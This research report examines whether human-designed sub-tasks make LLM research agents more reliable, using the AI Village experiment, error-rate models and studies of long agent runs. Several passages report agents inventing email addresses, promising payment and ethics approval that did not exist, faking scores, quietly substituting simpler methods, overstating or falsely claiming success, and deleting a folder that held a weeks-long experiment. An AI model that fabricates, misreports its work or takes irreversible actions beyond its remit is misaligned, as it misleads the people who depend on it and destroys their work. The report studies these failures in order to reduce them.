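# Dividing Research Among LLM Agents: When Human-Designed Sub-Tasks Improve Reliability

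## What it means for people to divide a research project among agents

Large language models (LLMs) can act as research agents that search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and draft the paper, often working for hours without human input. A person can give them the whole project as a single goal, or divide it into sub-tasks, write instructions for each, assign them to separate agents, and decide which results later work may rely on. People divide projects mainly in the hope of fewer failures, but doing so takes them time and gives up part of the goal of fully automated science.

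### An experiment without its conditions

The AI Village is a public project that gives LLM agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. According to the timeline kept by AI Digest, the group behind the project, the new goal on 8 September 2025 was to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Six models took part: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI.

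The agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI, and the plan grew quickly. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* reports that it reached 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a day-by-day summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents started with a 3×3×2 design, which has 18 conditions, and wanted a version of each for five scenarios. Even with only 18 conditions, 126 participants would leave seven people per condition if each person saw only one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also planned rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, although the agents had no bodies and no budget.

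After about thirty running hours over two weeks, the agents had 39 responses. On the last day Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no experimental conditions in it. The survey had asked for the last digit of each respondent's birth year, which the agents meant to use for random assignment. But none of them had built the step that turns a digit into a condition, so there were no groups to compare.

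Two of the six agents did nearly all the work. Claude Opus 4.1 built the survey, ran a pilot and analysed it, at one point declaring the sample biased based on three responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did most of the recruiting, first by email, largely to addresses it had made up, and then with a Twitter post. Grok 4 was supposed to plan the stimuli, the material that participants would see, but Opus took over that job, and by the eighth day Grok was playing a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro tested the survey, was banned from LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter, and finished by reporting on every error in the experiment. o3 spent almost the whole period on a log of 26 software bugs that Tekofsky considers fictional. GPT-5 helped with the log and wrote its own survey, which it never showed to anyone. That survey was more sensible than the one in use, except that it promised payment and an ethics board, neither of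 which existed.

People sent the agents three messages, which Tekofsky says were meant to keep them from misleading participants. The organisers suggested a design that did not promise money, confidentiality or ethics approval, and reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers, the channels that turned out to work best. AI Digest records that an organiser advised the agents on the fourth day to stop documenting bugs, keep to what they could do with a computer and an internet connection, and start running the study. On the ninth day he pointed out that nobody could promise confidentiality in a project that anyone can watch. According to the two accounts, these interventions changed the scope of the work and the promises to participants but did not divide the work, and nobody asked to see the survey before it went out.

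Newer models have since replaced all six, and some of the failures have disappeared. Looking back on 2025, AI Village reports that GPT-5.2 had not abandoned goals for spreadsheets or invented resources, as o3 had. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026) documents a similar goal that the organisers set in May 2026. Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 designed a blind test of whether AI judges favour their own answers, ran it under four conditions and released the results within the twenty hours they had. This time the data included the conditions, but they also included 160 scores that Gemini had generated with a heuristic instead of judging the answers, until GPT-5.5 noticed the problem.

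The 2025 episode also has no comparison group. AI Village calls the project's events existence proofs because each model ran as one copy with one accumulated memory, and another run might have gone differently. We therefore can't tell whether separate assignments, including one for randomisation, would have saved the study. Such comparisons are hard to make, as the Village's charity drives show. According to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), the agents raised about $2,000 in 2025, when people could join the chat and help, and $510 in 2026, with much stronger models and a closed chat. But most donors in 2025 were people following the project, and fewer people followed it in 2026, so the totals do not isolate the effect of human help.

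### Agents, pieces and checks

"Agent" has no standard definition in the research literature or in company usage, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents. It quotes OpenAI's phrase, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines agents by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. In this report, an *LLM agent* is a large language model that works in a loop, using tools such as code, search and files, until it judges the task done. Agents can misjudge when a task is done: *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's account of observing the Village from outside, describes agents that had no stable signal of completion and either kept elaborating a plan or stopped too soon.

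The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it work as an agent, including software, instructions and checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and model together. When one system does better than another, the model may therefore not be the reason.

A *piece* is a sub-task with its own inputs and result, given to one agent. A *decomposition* is the division of a project into pieces, whether by a person, a fixed program or a model. By these definitions, the Village agents had roles more than pieces. For example, "recruiter" names only an activity, whereas a piece would specify an input and a result, such as "take the tested survey and return 126 complete responses".

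The *assignment* is the written instructions for one piece: its aim, inputs, limits, the form of the result and the test for accepting it. Practitioners use similar lists. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its own multi-agent research system, in which each subagent needs an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. A lecture at UT Austin treats the instruction to an agent as a contract with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from decomposition because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority. Grok 4 had the stimuli as its task, but when Opus began writing them, nothing in the set-up determined which agent was responsible for them.

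A *check* is any test of a piece's result before later work relies on it. Anthropic sorts the graders used in evaluations into three types, which can also serve as checks inside a project. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible but rejects valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade open-ended work but needs calibrating against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. All three should check the outcome itself, not the agent's report of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may report a booking, but the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The Village study needed only a simple check of this kind. After three pilot responses, a script could have looked for a column recording each person's condition.

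Work stops at a *human gate* until a person approves, changes or rejects it. The *orchestrator* is the program or model that passes work between agents and tracks its state. The Village used a group chat in this role, which passed messages along but did not enforce an order of work.

### From a bare goal to gates between pieces

People can involve themselves in a project to very different degrees. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

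| What people supply | What the agents still decide |
|---|---|
| The goal only | The question, the method, the division of work, when to stop |
| The goal and a direction for each agent | How to pursue the direction, and what to hand back |
| Fixed stages | What happens within each stage |
| A full assignment for each piece | How to produce the result |
| Full assignments, with gates between pieces | How to produce the result, subject to approval before the next piece starts |

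Both Village research goals belong in the first row, apart from the organisers' interventions. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the second row. The researcher writes a plan with goals, metrics, constraints, failed approaches and promising directions, and the agent then runs experiments in a loop on its own for hours or days, revising the plan as it goes. The longest session lasted over 20 hours. The AI Scientist is an example of fixed stages. Its designers set one sequence for every project, from idea generation through code, analysis and manuscript to a simulated peer review.

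The last two rows resemble what Zimmer and colleagues call the collaborator level. At this level, the researcher describes one task, supplies the context, and reviews the output before assigning the next task. The agent works out how to do each task but never sets the direction of the research.

A *prescribed workflow*, a fixed sequence of steps that an agent must follow within its task, can appear in any row. For example, Zimmer and colleagues' rules for their long-running agent require it to change one variable per experiment and to evaluate with quick sanity checks before moving to full benchmarks. These rules constrain how the agent works without dividing the project. A narrow assignment can also leave the choice of method to the agent.

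### Who designs, who distributes, who approves

Arrangements within that range differ in who designs the pieces, who distributes them, and who approves the results. The same party often makes all three decisions. At the collaborator level, one researcher makes them all, and in the Village the agents made nearly all of them. But any one decision can be given to someone else without changing who makes the others.

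The clearest example is SAGA, the system presented in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025). A planner proposes objectives, an implementer and an optimizer pursue them, and an analyzer assesses progress. In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise the proposals of both the planner and the analyzer at every iteration. In semi-pilot mode they review only the analyzer's output, and in autopilot mode they review nothing. All three modes use the same four modules in the same order and differ only in which outputs scientists review.

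Designing sub-tasks is easy to separate from distributing them. A person can write ten assignments and leave a short script to send out each one when its inputs are ready. In Anthropic's research system, a model does both jobs. This lead agent breaks the query into subtasks and describes them to subagents. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple queries and had to be corrected.

Scales of autonomy tend to treat the three decisions as one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user, who is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The operator does the long-term planning and controls every step. The approver can see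 the agent's plan but only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions, while the observer has an activity log and an off-switch. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user therefore loses planning and approval roughly together. Feng and colleagues are right, though, that the level of autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They run the same hypothetical model, tools and request through all five roles, and even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each action.

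*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, treats workflow control, task execution, validation authority and scientific responsibility as separate axes, but then combines them into five levels. Level L2, where AI executes and people verify, includes both coding agents that do bounded tasks and The AI Scientist, which runs a whole research pipeline, because a person must still judge the output in both cases. This grouping makes sense for studying who vouches for a finding, but it puts under one label the two arrangements that most need to be compared to learn whether dividing the work helps.

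When a team divides a project and adds reviews at the same time, it is hard to tell which change improved reliability. Suppose a team replaces one autonomous run with five human-written assignments and reviews each result, and the error rate drops. The gain might come from the smaller pieces, the clearer instructions or the reviews. If it came from the reviews, the team could have kept the single run and added reviews during it. Human approval can also fail. Feng and colleagues worry about disengaged users who approve without looking, and they acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, human intervention can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

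### What a person's division might add

Models can divide work themselves. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists breaking a goal into subtasks, inspecting intermediate outputs and changing the plan as capabilities of agentic scientific systems. Outperforming a single undivided run is therefore a low bar for human-designed subtasks, and a harder test is whether they outperform the subtasks a model would have designed, under the same checks.

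The Village experiment suggests that a person might contribute a realistic view of the available means. Tekofsky judged that the agents could design a good experiment and carry out a bad one, but could not design a good one that they were able to carry out. The organisers knew there was no venue and no money. A person who will not produce the result can also decide, before work starts, what test it must pass. But neither contribution clearly requires a person. A model with an accurate list of its resources might plan within them, and a second model could hold the first to a test. Researchers have begun to measure directly whether agents can plan within their resources. Clark describes a benchmark that gives an agent a sample of unknown material and a simulator that may be physically wrong, and lets it design up to four more heating experiments.

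Dividing work among agents can also make the results worse. During the research week of May 2026, a larger group of Village agents compared code review by a single agent with a pipeline of proposer, skeptic, synthesizer and verifier. The pipeline did 12.5% worse in one session because information was lost when the synthesizer merged the findings. The agents then removed the synthesizer, but the gap stayed the same because the skeptic introduced factual errors and the proposer accepted them. The study was small and an earlier session had suffered from leaks between the conditions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, both faults came from dividing the work, since a single reviewer has no findings to merge and no other agent's errors to accept. A human-designed division carries the same risk at every handoff and also takes human time, while agents can already carry some projects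 from question to result on their own. The question is therefore what a human-designed division adds over a model's own, and for which kinds of research that is worth the time.

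## How errors add up over a long task, and what splitting it changes

Suppose a project takes n steps and every step has to be right. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, the project succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent gets all the steps right in 37% of runs if there are 100 steps, and in about one run in 23,000 if there are 1,000. A project with ten bigger steps, at 90% each, succeeds 35% of the time. A step counts as right if it is right after any repairs the agent makes, so an agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes has a higher p.

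### The time horizon as a half-life

We rarely know how many steps a research project will take, but we can often estimate how long a person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents on this scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes rather than how long the agent runs. For OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes.

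Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule behind these curves: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains. Survival analysis calls this a constant hazard rate. If q is the chance of getting through one minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is q^t. The horizon h is the length at which that chance is one half, so q^h = 1/2, and therefore

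S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks about a third as long as its horizon, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long.

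Ord plotted this curve against METR's data for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's own curve and others worse. Overall it fitted about as well, with one free parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15. The formula fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord ran no formal test of the fit and described the result as suggestive.

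### Splitting alone

If the failure rate is constant, dividing a task does not by itself change the chance of success. The probability that two pieces of lengths a and b both succeed is 2^(−a/h) × 2^(−b/h), which equals 2^(−(a+b)/h), the success rate of the undivided task. Ord makes the same point about an hour of work, which has the same chance of being completed whether it is counted as one task, six equal tasks, or one longer task followed by many one-minute tasks.

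Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a re-analysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, k, so that S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. Failures become rarer as the task goes on if k is below 1, and more frequent if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents would then do worse than the half-life formula predicts on tasks shorter than their horizon, and better on longer ones. Ord also warns that the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability is deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ by a factor of 20.

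How much dividing work helps or hurts depends heavily on k. When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, a single agent completes it half the time. Suppose the task is cut into nine equal pieces for nine fresh agents. If k is 0.6 for each piece, all nine succeed only 19% of the time, because every agent has to go through the risky early stage. If k is 1.5, all nine succeed 79% of the time.

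Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show which of these is true. The short and long tasks on the curve are different tasks, and some are harder per hour than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a horizon of one hour and the other half a horizon of sixteen, with a constant failure rate in each group. On the combined curve, the apparent failure rate drops from 27% in the first hour to under 5% in the ninth, because by then agents succeed almost only on the easier tasks. No agent in this example becomes more reliable during a task, and dividing a task of either kind would leave its success rate unchanged.

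Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the rate is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run succeeds on tasks twice as long, even if the tasks vary in difficulty. Both runs should succeed less often than the long run if the rate falls during a task, and more often if it rises. Zhao found no model in METR's data with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the five most capable models showed evidence of a rising rate, which would favour short, fresh runs. But the same pattern would appear if a task's difficulty for the agent grew faster than the time a person needs, and in the newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable assumption for estimating the effects of checks and handoffs, though it isn't an established law.

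Splitting can also change p. A fresh agent may make fewer mistakes than one with hours of earlier work in its context. *LEAD* (2026), a study of models on two puzzles, includes a baseline that gives the model only the current state and asks for a single move, so that earlier mistakes cannot build up in the context. But very small pieces may bring little benefit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the parts of a single task behave the same way, cutting a half-hour piece into fifteen two-minute pieces would make each one about as likely to fail as the original.

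### What a check adds

Suppose now that every piece has to pass a check. The check accepts every correct result and catches a share c of the faulty ones, and an agent redoes any rejected piece from scratch. On each attempt, the check accepts a correct result with probability p and a faulty one with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Anything else leads to another attempt. The result that finally passes is therefore correct with probability

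p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, this comes to 97.8% per piece. All ten pieces are then correct 80% of the time, up from 35% without a check. Each piece takes 1.09 attempts on average, so the agents do about 9% more work, not counting the checking itself. If the check catches only half of the faulty results, the project succeeds 58% of the time, and if it catches 95% of them, the project succeeds 95% of the time. Rejecting some correct results does less harm. If the check that catches 80% of faulty results also rejects a tenth of the correct ones, the project still succeeds 78% of the time, at 1.2 attempts per piece.

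The team could also leave the project whole and check only the finished result. A single run is right 35% of the time. If the check still catches 80% of faulty results and the agent starts over after each rejection, the accepted result is right 73% of the time. Most of the gain in this example comes from checking. Splitting the project adds another seven points and avoids a lot of repeated work, since the undivided project takes 2.1 complete runs on average. These figures depend on c, the share of faulty results a check catches, which a team has to measure for its own checks. A check may catch fewer errors in a whole project than in a small piece.

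*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the advantage of redoing only a small part with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but he finishes nine in ten of the units he starts.

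Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. His estimate counts only about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but most attempts use all ten, and counting every part gives a ratio nearer 2,000. Simon was mainly interested in how complex organisms could evolve in the time available, and he warned against taking the numerical estimate seriously for evolution.

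The watchmakers catch every failure because a failed assembly falls apart, so c is 1. Both men eventually produce perfect watches, and Hora's method only saves time. Research teams can miss failures because faulty research can look finished, as the AI Village survey did until the last day.

### Bad joints, wrong divisions and repeated errors

Dividing a project can also introduce errors when one agent hands work to the next. An agent may leave out a unit of measurement or misunderstand which data the previous agent excluded. If 2% of handoffs introduce an error that no check catches, a project split into ten pieces gets through all nine handoffs without such an error 83% of the time, and the success rate of the checked project falls from 80% to 67%.

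The division itself may also be wrong, for example by omitting a necessary piece or by having every piece measure the wrong quantity. A 10% chance of such a mistake lowers the success rate further, to 60%. Retries cannot repair it, because the agent works from the same assignment each time and the check tests the result against that assignment. Even if the check caught every faulty piece, the project would succeed only 75% of the time. If someone had divided the Village experiment into carefully checked pieces but left out random assignment, the study would still have had no groups to compare.

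The formula for retries assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Suppose instead that one piece in ten always fails, because the agent misreads its instructions the same way each time, and the rest always succeed. The success rate of single attempts is still 90%. But redoing the failing piece only produces more faulty results, each with a one-in-five chance of passing the check. With unlimited retries, one eventually passes, and the project's success rate is back at 35%. If half of all failures repeat this way, it is 54%. A limit on retries would not fix the piece, but it would alert someone that the piece needs a different agent or a better assignment.

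METR's data suggest this is a real problem. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Zhao found no clear extra agreement among runs launched at about the same time, as a shared cause such as a server problem might produce, although the test could easily have missed a modest effect. More likely, the attempts agree because some tasks suit a model better than others, so trying again changes little.

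### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took division and checking to an extreme. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models had to write out the entire solution, their success rate collapsed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current disk positions, and returned the next move and the resulting positions.

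The check was a vote among repeated answers. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the correct answer has probability p on each call and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins by a margin of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At one error per thousand calls, a margin of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all million moves correctly, and a margin of three would give 99.9%. The system also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was wrong, and badly formatted answers often showed confused reasoning too.

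The system solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three calls per move, more than three million in total, and those first three rounds accounted for nearly all of the cost. The required voting margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the expected cost grows in proportion to s ln s. Giving each agent more moves would make the cost rise exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because a vote helps only if every move in the sequence is right.

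Voting depends on errors that differ from call to call. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got none of them wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, requiring a larger voting margin would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

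The researchers divided the task themselves in advance, with one move per step, and every prompt contained a procedure that alternates between moving the smallest disk clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. Each step therefore had one correct answer, which a small model nearly always found, and a program could compare the votes exactly. The parts of a literature review or an experimental design rarely have a single correct answer that can be compared this way. The experiment is strong evidence that tiny, well-defined steps and repeated checks can keep errors from accumulating, but it doesn't show whether a model could have found the division itself. Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which agents broke multiplication problems into parts and voted on the proposed divisions. The agents solved every product of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with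 six digits, which shows that models can divide at least some tasks whose structure is clear.

### A 27-hour task in nine pieces

By November 2026, METR's time horizons had grown far beyond those in Ord's analysis. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. As horizons grow, people can also give agents larger sub-tasks.

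By definition, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes a 27-hour task half the time. Splitting the task into nine three-hour pieces raises the success rate to 2^(−1/9), or 92.6%, per piece, but leaves it at 50% overall. If a check catches 80% of faulty results, each accepted piece is correct 98.4% of the time and the whole task about 87% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other divisions and lists agent work in human hours, including retries.

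| Pieces | No check | Check with c = 0.8 | Same check, 2% errors at each joint | Agent work with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 83% | 45 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 86% | 82% | 32 hours |
| 9 | 50% | 87% | 74% | 29 hours |
| 27 | 50% | 87% | 51% | 28 hours |

A single check at the end brings the success rate to 83%. Splitting the task into nine pieces adds less than four percentage points, and a 2% error rate where the pieces are joined more than cancels that gain, although splitting still saves about 16 hours of agent work. Using more pieces hardly helps, even if joining them introduces no errors. For small pieces, the check reduces the rate of undetected failure to a fifth of what it would be without the check, equivalent to giving the agent a 135-hour horizon, and no number of pieces improves on that.

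The comparison changes when the task is much longer than the horizon, which may be common in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on extrapolation and on different kinds of work, so they do not give a horizon for research, but they are reason enough to try the calculation with a shorter one.

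If an agent's horizon for a certain kind of research were 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's figure, it would complete a 27-hour project about once in a thousand runs. With a final check and unlimited retries, the accepted result would be correct only 0.5% of the time, because nearly everything that reached the check would be faulty. Splitting the project into nine pieces and applying the same check to each would raise this to 15%, or 13% with the 2% joint errors. A 13% success rate is still poor, but it is about 27 times the rate with the final check alone.

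Even within METR's set of tasks, the 50% success rate is less exact than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent with a nominal horizon of 27 hours would then have anywhere between a 20% and a 74% chance of completing a 27-hour task. A team deciding whether to divide its project would do better to run the agent several times on a few typical pieces and count how often it fails, and how often it fails in the same way.

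## What goes wrong in one long agent run

Whether smaller sub-tasks would help depends on what went wrong, which a failure rate doesn't show. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Three of them failed, and the paper describes them in enough detail to consider whether a human-designed sub-task would have prevented each failure, exposed it or made no difference.

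### Four attempts and one paper

The system had six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One proposed an idea by combining two published papers, and another turned the idea into testable hypotheses. The other four planned the experiments, evaluated the output, decided what to revise after a failure, and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to write and run the experiments and draft the paper. All the agents worked from a shared folder and chose which files to read. People had fixed the stages in advance, but the experimental work was still one long job for a single coding agent.

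The first project, on agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi, failed during coding. Two others dealt with world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. Both produced results, but the evaluation stage showed that the experiments had not tested their hypotheses.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by asking a model the same thing several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. This missed 85–98% of jailbreaks. The revision agent then changed the question to why the method fails, and the main answer was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, which the detector counts as a sign of safety. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254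 valid submissions, including this paper. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it borderline scores.

Trehan and Chopra had picked this project because it looked feasible, as it needed data analysis and no complex model training. By then they had also changed how the system generated hypotheses. People still had to point out degenerate outputs and tone down the claims in the draft. One success in four is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the system was, but the failures are informative.

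### Lost settings and quiet substitutions

As sessions grew longer, the agents lost track of earlier decisions. Claude Code made up new hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) instead of using those in the plan, and it called functions with the wrong arguments because it misremembered how it had defined them. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files and didn't go back to the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

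Smaller sub-tasks should prevent much of this. An agent that only has to train one baseline can receive the settings as an input, and its context holds little else. Trehan and Chopra did part of this by putting the settings in a configuration file that accompanied every task prompt, and by having Claude Code write a log at the end of each session. The logs helped until there were so many files that managing them became a problem.

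Newer models still lose instructions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a pair of case studies published in July, found that agents failed to follow some of their instructions after compaction, when the harness shortens old context to make room. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks step by step in four settings, including web browsing and databases, and collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, each made up a growing share of the failures.

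A second problem, which Trehan and Chopra call implementation drift, occurs when the agent runs into a technical obstacle and builds something simpler than the plan requires. The clearest case is the first world-model project, which was supposed to train a world model that represents chance together with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. The planner could handle only one state at a time, but the training loop sent it batches. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and it kept hitting the cloud service's time limits. Claude Code then rewrote the training script around a standard actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another scores them. The new version ran much faster and kept the joint training, but it dropped the tree search, which the project was meant to test.

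A human could probably have prevented this by making the planner a separate sub-task, with an assignment that required tree search and a test that it could process a small batch in a set time. The fault would then have shown up before any long training run. The sub-tasks in the Hanabi project also seem to have been too large. The system asked for the whole implementation in a single file, and in one run the agent delivered code that it described in comments as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton".

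Drift can also begin early in a run, without a timeout. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, includes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to measure a specific method. In the sixth round, before writing any code, it chose a different method that was easier to implement, and it later reported that method's result. Checking the code for the required method would have exposed the substitution, but a shorter task would not have ruled it out.

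### Old habits in a fresh agent

The coding agent also kept returning to tools that were common in its training data. It used an outdated command for the cloud service despite having the current documentation, and it installed an unmaintained Hanabi package. When people told it to use an alternative, it did so until an unrelated error occurred, then attributed the error to the new package and switched back. In the jailbreak project, it loaded a dataset as if the data had only the usual prompt and response columns, and missed a separate column with context that the prompts needed.

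Dividing the project into smaller pieces doesn't fix this problem, because a fresh agent has the same training as the old one. It could even cause the same mistake in several places. A check or a better input does help. A short script can compare the installed packages with a list, and a person can supply working code so that the agent has no reason to choose for itself.

The second world-model project needed Dreamer, a well-known method, as a baseline. The original code was written in TensorFlow, but the instructions mentioned "modern ML practices", so the agent rewrote it in PyTorch, a more popular library. The new version passed zeros to the part of the network that should have learned from rewards, so that part learned nothing. If that original code had been a fixed input, the agent would not have had to rewrite it.

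Trehan and Chopra's remedy was to delay technical detail. Libraries and datasets named in the early stages tended to be old, and the later stages kept using them. They kept ideas and plans abstract and supplied library documentation only when coding began. This reduces one source of bad defaults, but they report that the agent still went back to old versions after errors.

### Success reported too early

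The agents regularly reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. During writing, Claude Code called the work "the first ever paper" in its field or described its contributions as "seminal", whatever the results were. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human feedback rewards agreeable, optimistic answers. They did not test this, but they found a more direct cause in their own system. The evaluation agent was reading the coding agent's reports on its experiments, so its evaluations were too optimistic as well. To correct this, they had the evaluation agent read the raw logs and original data.

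A smaller sub-task gives a check something definite to examine, but it does not make an agent's report more honest. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment in which an agent guided only by prompts claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the results passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system itself rejected unverified claims. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 research runs by eight combinations of model and harness. All eight shared the same core failure patterns, but their fabrication rates varied substantially, so a team can't assume that a rate measured on one system applies to another.

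A quick look at the last step of a run is a poor way to check whether the run succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, by models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. In software engineering and computer use, 84% of the failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

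Even a run that passes its test can do damage elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, yet the benchmark scored the task as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A sub-task can prevent this kind of harm if its agent can write only to its own files. Without that limit, a short task would be just as exposed.

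### Experiments that could not answer the question

Trehan and Chopra list two more failure modes, weak domain knowledge and weak scientific taste, which are hard to separate. The plan for the second world-model project was to train Dreamer on a fixed set of recorded data, although Dreamer has to gather new experience as it learns. Its baseline scored 95% below published results, but the agents tested the hypothesis anyway. The first world-model project used a simple game called FrozenLake, where the new method and the baseline both avoided nearly every catastrophe, so the test could not show a difference between them. It also used only one random seed, so there was no way to tell how much the results varied by chance.

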